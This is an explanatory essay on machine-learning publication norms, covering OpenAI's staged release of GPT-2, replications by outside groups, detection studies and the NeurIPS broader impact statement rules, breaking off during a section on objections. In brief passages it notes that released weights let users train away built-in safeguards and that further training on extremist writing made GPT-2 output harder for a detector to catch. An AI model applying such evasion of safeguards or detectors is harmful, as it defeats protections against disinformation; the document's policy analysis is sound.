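# The debate over publication norms in machine learning research

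## Why machine learning published openly, and the case for limits

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its researchers have long put most of their work online for free, including the paper, the code behind it and often the finished system. A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers release, when, to whom and with what accompanying information. Since 2019 researchers have argued over whether the norm should change for work that people could use to do harm. The argument became public in February 2019, when the research laboratory OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2. It spread to the NeurIPS conference, which in 2020 required authors to write about the effects of their work on society, and to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that issued recommendations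 in 2021.

### How the field publishes

Conferences organise the field more than journals do. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and describes how researchers usually publish. They train a model with some change to the usual method, test it on standard tasks against similar models, and write up the result in about eight pages. They submit the paper to a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where other researchers judge its scientific merit, and often post it as a preprint, which anyone can read without waiting for the reviewers. They also post the code on a site such as GitHub. When training takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, colleagues generally expect them to share the trained model too, along with any new dataset.

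Researchers have practical reasons to share their papers, code and models. Readers can use the code to rerun an experiment and the model to check that it performs as the paper reports. Nobody owns the ideas in a published paper, so later authors may build on them as long as they cite it. Researchers' careers also depend on papers, since employers ask for them in job advertisements and laboratories consider them when deciding on promotions. Companies train a large share of the biggest models, at a cost few university groups can afford. When a model is posted, poorer groups can study a system they could not have built.

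Researchers feel strongly about openness. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that put its papers behind a subscription. They also point out that research is less open in practice than the ideal suggests. Few laboratories always publish a working system, and many papers lack the data, code or detail that other researchers would need to replicate the results easily. Google, for instance, has trained models on an in-house image collection that it does not share. The reasons are often practical or commercial, and risk to society has no specific role in these arrangements as Shevlane describes them. The new question was whether danger could also be a reason to withhold research.

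The question is most pressing for model weights, the learned numbers, sometimes billions of them, that make up a trained model. Weights are both the most exact description of a model and the working model itself, so anyone who has them can copy, run and adapt it without the developer's help. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, notes that developers cannot recall weights after release and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further. A developer who keeps the weights and offers the model through an interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020, can still watch for misuse and step in.

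### The first proposals for limits

Dual-use research has legitimate purposes, but people can also use its results to cause harm. Biologists and computer security specialists had argued about it for years before Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) raised the problem for machine learning in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI. They forecast cheaper phishing, faked voices and automated propaganda, and asked whether it might be right for machine learning researchers to delay publishing some findings for security reasons, or not to publish them at all.

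Brundage and colleagues proposed no rule but listed mechanisms that deserved study, among them assessing risk before publication, giving access through a central provider who keeps the code, and sharing within a group that meets security conditions. The reasoning behind all of these is that disclosure has degrees, from a vague description, through pseudocode, to source code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power another person needs to get the same result, which slows both misuse and legitimate work. They conceded that limits on code would probably never succeed fully, since a well-funded attacker can steal it, but they saw a benefit in hindering less capable actors. They also warned that a laboratory might cite the risk of misuse when its real motive was competition, and they asked anyone who adopted new restrictions to state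 the reasons publicly.

OpenAI was publishing most of its research when it released its charter the same year, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing work on safety, policy and standards would matter more. Eight years later, in *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not repeat this expectation and called the old worry about GPT-2's weights misplaced.

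### Two precedents

Coordinated disclosure is the computer security practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker or to a coordinator, the maker writes a patch, and the details come out with the patch or when an agreed period ends. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, allows 45 days. Its staff think a shorter deadline would not realistically help, because large organisations already struggle to meet this one. They also do not keep unpatched flaws secret indefinitely, because people constantly discover and disclose flaws, often before a fix exists. An older name for the practice is "responsible disclosure", a phrase OpenAI later borrowed for GPT-2. In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC's staff object that "responsible" is vague and draws attention to who is good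 or bad.

A harder case came from biology in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on mutations that let the H5N1 bird flu virus pass through the air between ferrets, a common laboratory stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what to do. The board had no legal power over publication, but when it recommended removing key details, *Science* and *Nature* both held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

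In March 2012 the board reversed its position. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. The majority judged that the revised papers did not give immediate instructions for making a virus both highly lethal and airborne, and that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be used directly to cause harm. Another reason for the reversal was that redaction only works if someone passes the missing details to the people who need them. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism for this existed and no agency would take on the job. US policy afterwards focused on which experiments the government should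 fund. Epstein notes that even the 2024 version of that policy does not cover privately funded work.

### The offence-defence argument

Flu viruses and software flaws support different publication norms, so the right norm for machine learning depends on which of them it resembles. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that their colleagues had been borrowing norms from computer security without checking that they applied.

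They start from the premise, accepted by both camps, that publishing a risky result can help people who want to misuse it and also people who want to stop them. Its effect on security therefore depends on who gains more. Their next premise is that this balance varies with the properties of the field. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help anyone design a shelter, whereas knowledge of a software flaw is very useful for repairing it. They conclude that a disclosure rule from one field cannot be applied to another without comparing those properties.

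Publication gives attackers little if they would have had the knowledge anyway, through their own discovery or from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another research group would soon have published the same thing; they argue that a researcher should ask what decision the whole field ought to make. How much publication helps attackers also depends on their capacity to absorb and apply the work, including whether they read the literature, how much they would need beyond the paper, and whether they can use a defensive finding, such as the design of a detector, to get around the defense.

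Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but could not have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". Who these people are depends on what is published. A new insight helps skilled groups that had nearly found it. Code matters more to less skilled people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. Model weights matter most to those who cannot pay to train a model.

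Defenders, too, may already know what the paper contains, or may be unable to use it. Their gain also depends on how many people the publication prompts to work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how easily it can be spread. There may be no solution if the weakness is fundamental to the system, or if the attack is impossible to detect or would overwhelm any defence. A fix is easy to spread when one company can impose it centrally, but hard when millions of people must change what they do.

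When a web browser has a flaw that lets a hostile page run its own code, the maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users who never hear of the problem. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. It therefore makes good sense to wait for the patch and then tell everyone about the flaw.

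A text generator that writes convincing product reviews exploits readers' habit of treating fluent, specific prose as a sign that a customer wrote it. No software update can fix that habit, and people would lose something useful if they dropped it. A shop could run a detector, but detectors have limits. A University of Washington team built Grover, a fake news generator, to study the threat. They found that after a detector had filtered Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them. Warning the public may only teach readers to distrust honest reviews too. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, arguing that screening for such calls might require surveillance and would flag ordinary conversations.

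They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. The conclusion doesn't account for scientific progress, economic growth or any other benefit of openness, any of which might outweigh the harm. It is based on the structure of the problem and a handful of examples, without any measurement of misuse.

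The security side of the comparison has since changed. Security teams commonly give a software maker up to 90 days to produce a patch, but in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (2026), the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the assumptions behind that window no longer hold. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) includes a call for governments and vendors to work together on faster patching. This narrows the gap between the two fields, but only because software has become harder to defend, which doesn't make a text generator any safer to publish.

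### The reply from openness

Advocates of openness can accept the whole framework and still favour publication. If determined attackers can rebuild a withheld model, secrecy delays them and adds some expense, but it also shuts out the academics and small firms who would have studied the model and built defences. Rowan Zellers of the Grover team defended the model's release on similar grounds. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, published his own team's text generator in full and at once, arguing that researchers need such tools to guard against misuse. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, observe that restriction can also leave a few research groups in control of how the technology develops. Some participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop thought concentrated power was the biggest threat from AI.

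This reply is hard to rebut when the attacker is a state with its own research staff. It is weaker for the larger number of fraudsters who have neither the talent nor the computers, all of whom Shevlane and Dafoe insist on counting. Some defenders also don't depend on publication. A company like Facebook employs many AI researchers and may well reach the same insight first. A good deal therefore depends on how much it takes to replicate the work, which differs between an idea, a program and a set of weights.

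### From full release to none

That is a reason to stop treating publication as a yes-or-no decision. Ovadya and Whittlestone, writing about machine-generated audio, video, images and text, distinguish what a researcher releases, when, and to whom. Their options can be combined in many ways, though for some options the nearest example comes from another field or is only an illustration.

| Option | Example |
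|---|---|
| Everything, to everyone, at once | Salesforce's text generator |
| Larger versions in stages | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Release on a set date | A software flaw, 45 days after the report to CERT/CC |
| Release after periodic review | A team reconsiders the risk every two months |
| Release after an outside event | A team waits until another group has replicated the work |
| Access on request | Grover's larger weights, for some months by email |
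| Access for people with a safety rating | Biology's safety levels, with Ebola at level 4 |
| Access within a trusted community | Security centres where companies share information about attacks |
| A product for vetted customers | Synthesia, a synthetic video company |
| A paper without code | Face2Face, which alters facial expressions in video |
| Nothing | The Manhattan Project's work on the atomic bomb |

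The case for the middle rows rests on what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the access ratchet. Once access to a technology has widened, it generally cannot narrow again, so even a temporary delay may be worthwhile. Face2Face had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. Withholding the code may have contributed to that delay, but a shortage of engineers could also explain it.

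Delay also requires cooperation, because a group that ignores a shared restriction gains an edge over those that follow it. Hagendorff (2019) noted in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that while OpenAI, Facebook and others held back full-size models, free websites were offering simpler versions of the same abilities. Someone also has to decide who gets access. In 2019, researchers who offered models on request were vetting applicants themselves, often by looking them up on Google.

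## The staged release of GPT-2 and how researchers reacted

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that estimates which word is likely to come next and can write text one word at a time. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, collected by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The method was the same as for OpenAI's first GPT model, but with more than ten times the data and ten times the parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which included samples of its writing. In the best-known sample, GPT-2 continued a two-sentence opening into a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Getting a sample this good usually took a few tries. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. The model also sometimes made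 errors such as describing fires burning under water.

That day OpenAI published a technical paper, along with the smallest of four versions of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI said it staged the release because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It also wanted the field to start working out publication norms, and called its decision an experiment that might prove wrong. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane interviewed under the pseudonym Cameron, said norms had to start changing "when it will seem like a big joke", or the field would not be ready when they mattered. Cameron and his colleagues also wanted to frame the subject before Google did. In January 2019 they had read a Google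 post that listed long, realistic articles among the uses of a similar model, and they expected Google to release its work in the usual way.

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it named the approach "staged release", meaning it would publish successively larger versions and study the effects after each step. The table uses the corrected sizes from OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

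| Date in 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions |
| 20 August | 774 million | First report on social effects, a model-sharing contract for others to reuse |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Final report, code for a detector |

In May, OpenAI also began sharing the larger versions with selected partners. Four institutions eventually studied them: Cornell University examined how readers respond to machine-written news, the Middlebury Institute examined use by extremists, the University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined detection of machine-written text.

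### What the critics objected to

Many academics thought GPT-2 too ordinary to deserve special treatment. In his blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), machine learning professor Zachary Lipton called the work good but conventional, and expected any of tens of laboratories to produce something similar within a month or two. Having trained a model to write fake product reviews in 2015, he agreed that machine-written text posed risks, but he could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding one model among many.

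Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied with test scores in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). One test, LAMBADA, requires a model to guess a missing word from the wider context of a passage. It is scored by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6, while the previous record was 99 and people score about 1 to 2. On a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell only from 18.3 to 17.5, and one researcher joked on Twitter that this small gain had made the model dangerous. Zelikman conceded that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thought the academics had missed the point. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he argued that the public cares about what a technology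 can do, and that the hard step is often showing that something is possible at all.

The two sides mostly agreed that OpenAI had got a new result from a familiar method. The familiarity Lipton pointed to makes GPT-2 easier to copy but not harmless, because a fraudster needs only the result. Shevlane argues more generally that AI advances through many small papers, so it is hard to say at which one the work becomes dangerous. A laboratory that must justify caution by pointing to something new will neglect the risks that older models share. For example, OpenAI warned about fake text but said little about surveillance, although people can use language models to sort and monitor what others write. Earlier models could already do that about as well as GPT-2.

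Anima Anandkumar, a prominent machine learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait, according to Lipton. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied on Twitter that the lab was worried about impersonation and fake news. The Next Web reported in *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, and some of them tried the full model before other researchers could. Lipton thought both sides might be partly right, since the fear could be genuine but OpenAI had a history of promoting immature work and playing up its safety aspects.

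Shevlane's interviews provide some evidence that OpenAI was sincere. Cameron recalled that colleagues were worried during 2018 and that people told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. But Cameron was one of the people the critics were accusing, and OpenAI was raising capital in 2019 as it moved away from being a non-profit. The charge of insincerity would have been hard to escape anyway, because anyone who says a model is unusually dangerous also implies that it is unusually capable, and researchers compete for credit for capable models.

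Critics also complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check its claims. Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that people would believe OpenAI because of its reputation, but that less honest laboratories would copy its secrecy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. OpenAI had also used the phrase "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. The EFF rejected the comparison because no vendor could repair the public's trust in fluent text and OpenAI had set no date for full release.

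Hugh Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end. OpenAI never gave a date in advance, but it partly addressed his complaint in May, when it published about 250,000 sample texts for each version and setting. Outsiders could then judge how well the large model wrote without having access to it.

Rowan Zellers, who led the work on the fake news generator Grover, objected that withholding the model kept researchers from preparing defences. OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of one of the smaller versions, without the weights or any control over how it selected words. Solaiman and colleagues replied that a release helps people misuse a model as well as defend against misuse, and that defences can fail.

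The detection results suggest that Zellers was partly right. His team had concluded that the best detector of a text generator is the generator itself, and their largest detector was 92% accurate on Grover's output. OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full GPT-2, but it was based on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, and it consistently outperformed a detector of the same size built from GPT-2. A defender can therefore build a fairly accurate detector from sample texts alone. But the Middlebury team found that further training on extremist writing made GPT-2's output much harder for Grover to recognise, and researchers need the weights to study that kind of evasion. Even 95% accuracy is too low for a website that checks millions of genuine posts, and OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or more.

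### The copies

Lipton's estimate that replication would take a month or two implied that delay was futile. Howard expected it to take at least a couple of months, and Zelikman a few. OpenAI had anticipated this objection and said its strategy would limit the number of organisations able to release such a model at first and give others time to talk.

Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI started on Grover in April and published it in late May. They released the training code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size, but withheld the largest generator from the public until September. Grover was the same size as GPT-2 but better at generating fake news, because a user could specify the headline and the website to imitate. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. Model size was therefore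 a poor basis for deciding what to withhold, if the goal was to prevent fake news.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had rebuilt the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy promised to release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and had never used this type of model before. Clark called him and described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had published, including Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy acknowledged the concern but still leaned towards release.

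A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then told Leahy that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it mattered whether laboratories with more dangerous systems could take their time without other researchers mocking or undercutting them. This was OpenAI's second reason, and it persuaded Leahy although the first had not. He changed his mind at once because he did not want to be the famous first case of someone breaking such a norm. His model also turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's, though he wrote in *Addendum* that this did not affect his main argument.

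Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released a replication of the full-size GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI reported that nobody had published a model of that size. It scored slightly worse than OpenAI's largest version on most tests and better than the second largest. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that they wanted others to be able to build on the model, and pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult. They had first hoped to study GPT-2 itself but could not get access. They also rebuilt the training data, which people were downloading nearly 500,000 times a month by 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*.

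In September Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and let users choose the style of the text, such as posts from a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. Salesforce's researchers discussed the release with staff at the Partnership on AI but not with OpenAI's policy team. In a companion paper they argued that a model's effects depend on the people who adapt it later. They estimated that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while adapting Google's similar model BERT to a new task cost about $3. Shevlane reports that a member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from this difference in cost, arguing that the laboratory that trains a model has the best chance to influence its use and gives up that chance when it posts the weights.

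### What a copy cost and how long the delay lasted

The estimates of what it took to train a model like GPT-2 differ by a factor of fifty.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | Gokaslan | One attempt, lasting more than a month |
| About $20,000 | Howard | Ten months on eight purchased processors |
| $25,000 to $50,000 | Shevlane | Rented computing |
| About $43,000 | Leahy | The computing he used |
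| $50,000 to $100,000 | Howard | One month on 80 rented processors, with trial and error at the upper end |
| $250,000 | Salesforce's researchers | Training GPT-2 |
| $500,000 | Gokaslan and Cohen | Ten models, of which the first was the best |

Much of the variation in cost estimates comes from how long the builder is willing to wait and whether the figure includes failed attempts. Most estimates for a single model fall between $10,000 and $100,000, which is little for a government or a company. Howard thought the most serious threat was a foreign power with this kind of money. He declined to say whether OpenAI should release the model. Releasing it would bring misuse sooner, but keeping it secret would leave fewer defences and less public understanding.

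Most students could not have afforded this sum, but Leahy and the Brown pair paid nothing because Google gave them computing time on its own chips. Those chips were then the easiest to train such a model on, and Gokaslan believed that Google wanted papers demonstrating this. Google asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. The cost has since fallen sharply, at least for the smallest version. Willison (2024) describes a way to train that version from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

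The Brown copy appeared six months and eight days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI released the full model after nearly nine months. Shevlane estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a comparable model. The lower figure roughly corresponds to late May, when Zellers began emailing Grover's largest weights to applicants he had barely vetted. Howard and Zelikman had therefore forecast the delay more accurately than Lipton.

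Technical difficulty only partly explains why so few models like GPT-2 were public. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most had not released their models. Hugging Face, a company that strongly supported open-source AI, said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought that OpenAI exaggerated the risk of fake news, but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard withheld a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Nvidia published the code for a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but withheld the weights. Cameron says it did so to avoid bad publicity. Few of these groups seem to have withheld models because they shared OpenAI's estimate of the danger. Courtesy and fear of criticism can delay releases for some months, but they are weak support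 for a longer restriction.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. It slowed the spread of the model and several laboratories cooperated, but the people who could copy GPT-2 were too numerous and scattered to coordinate. Companies found it easier to comply because they review papers before publication and can tell their staff not to release something, while universities have little power to do so. Shevlane also blames OpenAI's limited access for part of the leakage, since both Zellers's group and the Brown students built their own models after failing to get adequate access to GPT-2.

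### What OpenAI found

During the staged release, OpenAI monitored public websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly after the first press coverage, but this had declined by mid-May. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding. A few stated plans, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out.

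This is fair evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about states and skilled criminals, who do not plan in public forums. The report concedes that OpenAI could not rule out their involvement, and adds that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The evidence is also limited because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the period.

The experiments on readers were less reassuring. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article, had it write continuations, and picked the most readable. In results OpenAI published in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones. In the final report, readers found selected articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about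 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real *Times* articles.

In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain used a script instead of a person to filter the output, as a large disinformation campaign might. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The full model was only slightly better than the 774-million-parameter version, mainly in its best articles. OpenAI had therefore released most of GPT-2's power to persuade by August, and withholding the full model after that gave fairly little protection. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

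### What researchers in general thought

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report a survey in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that is a better guide to ordinary opinion than the arguments on blogs and Twitter, which came from people who felt strongly enough to write. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full model.

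Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, which they described as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing a work. Of those surveyed, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

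The team also showed each person three items from a list of seven and asked how openly researchers should share them, on a scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Respondents chose the strictest answer 84% of the time for a high-level description of the methods, but only 22% of the time for the trained model. On average, they wanted researchers to share code, data and models but did not go as far as requiring it.

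Most respondents therefore did not believe that a laboratory must always publish its weights, but this does not mean they approved of what OpenAI did. Someone can favour discussion before publication and still think GPT-2 should have been released at once, and a researcher may excuse others from sharing a model because of cost or commercial interest. The low response rate also calls for some caution, and respondents were more often academics and had fewer citations than non-respondents. The team found no significant difference between academics and industry researchers on sharing. If companies followed OpenAI more readily than universities did, the more likely reason is their control over their staff.

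## The NeurIPS broader impact statement and the rules that replaced it

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the good and bad effects the work might have on society. Unlike OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which was one laboratory's decision about one model, this rule applied to everyone who wanted to publish at the conference. A year later NeurIPS dropped the separate statement but kept a question about harm and expanded its ethics review.

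### Where the idea came from

The idea came from *It's Time to Do Something* by Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), which they had first posted on a blog in March 2018. They argued that computing research was changing society while its papers mentioned only the benefits, which they called "a serious and embarrassing intellectual lapse". They proposed making discussion of negative effects part of peer review. They expected researchers to respond by changing what they built, doing more work on reducing harm and reading more social science.

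NeurIPS also had a more immediate problem with complaints on Twitter about papers it had accepted in 2019, according to one of its organisers, whom Shevlane interviewed under the pseudonym Taylor. One paper presented a method for generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice, and a well-known AI ethics researcher called it transphobic. Critics also attacked a paper on predicting whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or right-leaning publication. That paper included a method for altering politicians' faces to look more left-wing or right-wing. The outgoing organisers told their successors to deal with the problem, and a colleague showed the new programme chairs the proposal by Hecht and others.

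Shevlane thinks the critics of both papers objected mainly to questionable assumptions about people. That concern differs from OpenAI's fear that strangers would download a model and misuse it, and it helps explain how the NeurIPS rules developed.

### What NeurIPS required in 2020

In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), the programme chairs told authors to include a statement on the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, covering both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. The rule applied to every submission, and *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports that there were more than 9,000.

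NeurIPS gave authors little guidance. In its answers to their questions, NeurIPS (2020) linked to advice from Hecht and from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. It let authors write that the statement did not apply if their work was very theoretical or general, and supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". Taylor told Shevlane that the organisers were vague on purpose, because they hoped the first year's statements would serve as examples for later authors.

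NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) required reviewers to answer whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, and whether the paper raised ethical concerns, for instance because its data reinforced unfair bias or its main purpose was to cause harm. A reviewer with concerns was to explain them briefly without changing the paper's score. If the area chair overseeing the paper's review agreed, the paper went to reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning. NeurIPS would accept it only if they assessed it positively, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020).

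The chairs warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, but promised not to reject one solely because of its statement. These rules are compatible because the first applies to the research and the second to the statement. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos thought the wording could cause confusion. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), they found it plausible that reviewers flagged some papers because of their statements. Shevlane adds that a good statement could help a paper that raised concerns avoid rejection.

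In the end the ethics reviewers saw 13 papers, all with strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic datasets, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), which cites the programme chairs' October 2020 account. Prunkl and colleagues give no outcome for the other two. Shevlane cites the same account for the 13 papers and four rejections, and VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections.

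A rejection did not keep the work from the public. NeurIPS accepted papers that their authors had already posted online, and the same call for papers strongly encouraged authors to submit code and data. Shevlane contrasts this with a 1939 attempt at secrecy, in which the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged for the journal *Physical Review* to register new papers on nuclear fission but delay printing them. The scheme failed because a French team published the key result in *Nature*. The NeurIPS rule affected what authors wrote about their work but did not restrict its release.

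### What authors wrote

Abuhamad and Rheault, who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, surveyed 50 researchers through Slack channels, email lists and social media. Thirty-seven of them had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. About 84% of the submitters wrote the statement with no help beyond their co-authors, and the vast majority spent less than two hours on it. More than 75% believed the statements had not counted at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. The percentages are rough because the sample was a small group of volunteers, but the statements themselves also suggest that many authors spent little time on them.

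In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. To find authors who had opted out, the team counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements. They classed 185 as opt-outs, or 10% of the total, though some were borderline.

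| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Impact statements varied much more by subject than by employer. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers by academics alone and 7% for papers by industry researchers alone, though the industry figure represents only eight statements. Papers whose authors all worked in the United States had longer statements than papers from China (182 words against 135), which may partly reflect the difficulty of writing in a second language. Ashurst and colleagues were more surprised by a gap between two applied fields. Statements in language papers averaged 223 words even without the GPT-3 paper, while those in computer vision papers averaged 166, although surveillance is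 an obvious use of computer vision.

The team also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" as a rough measure of balance. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" outnumbered synonyms of "limitation" by about two to one. The method probably understates the tilt toward benefits, because an author can mention a use in medicine as a benefit without using any of the positive words.

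Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted passages by theme. Efficiency came up most often, in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). The environment appeared in 10%, and effects on work and on the media in about 6% each. Efficiency and robustness are technical merits, and authors did not always connect them to any effect on people. Some authors listed only benefits, while others described benefits at length and then added a brief warning, such as that the military could use any method of this kind.

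Shevlane chose five statements at random and reprinted them. One shows how an author could take the task seriously and still miss much of it. It comes from *Forget About the LiDAR*, a paper by Juan Luis GonzalezBello and Munchurl Kim on using a single image to estimate how far away objects are. Lidar is a laser sensor that measures such distances directly. More than half of the statement summarises the method and explains how to extend it to video. GonzalezBello and Kim then write that they see no ethical implication in their research, because estimating depth is a low-level task.

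The researchers then discuss safety. A self-driving car is in more danger if its software places an obstacle too far away than too close, so they checked which error their program tends to make. On average, it places objects slightly too close, by a factor of 1.016, and the researchers conclude that it "seems to be on the safer side". They end by noting that safety-critical systems need redundancy checks.

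This is useful to an engineer, and an outside ethicist could hardly have supplied it. But an average does not show how often the program places a pedestrian too far away, or whether it does so more often in the dark. The authors do not consider whether carmakers might leave out the laser sensor to save money, though the title almost suggests it, or mention drones and weapons, which also need to judge distance. They seem to have regarded safety as engineering and ethics as a separate subject that did not concern them.

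### The objections

Some of the researchers in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey said they were not qualified to judge the effects of their work on society. Prunkl and colleagues take this concern seriously. They note that asking computer scientists for a paragraph on ethics may suggest that the subject is easy, since few people would ask an ethicist to add a paragraph on efficient algorithms. But they argue that technical researchers are well placed to foresee applications of their methods and to know where the methods fail.

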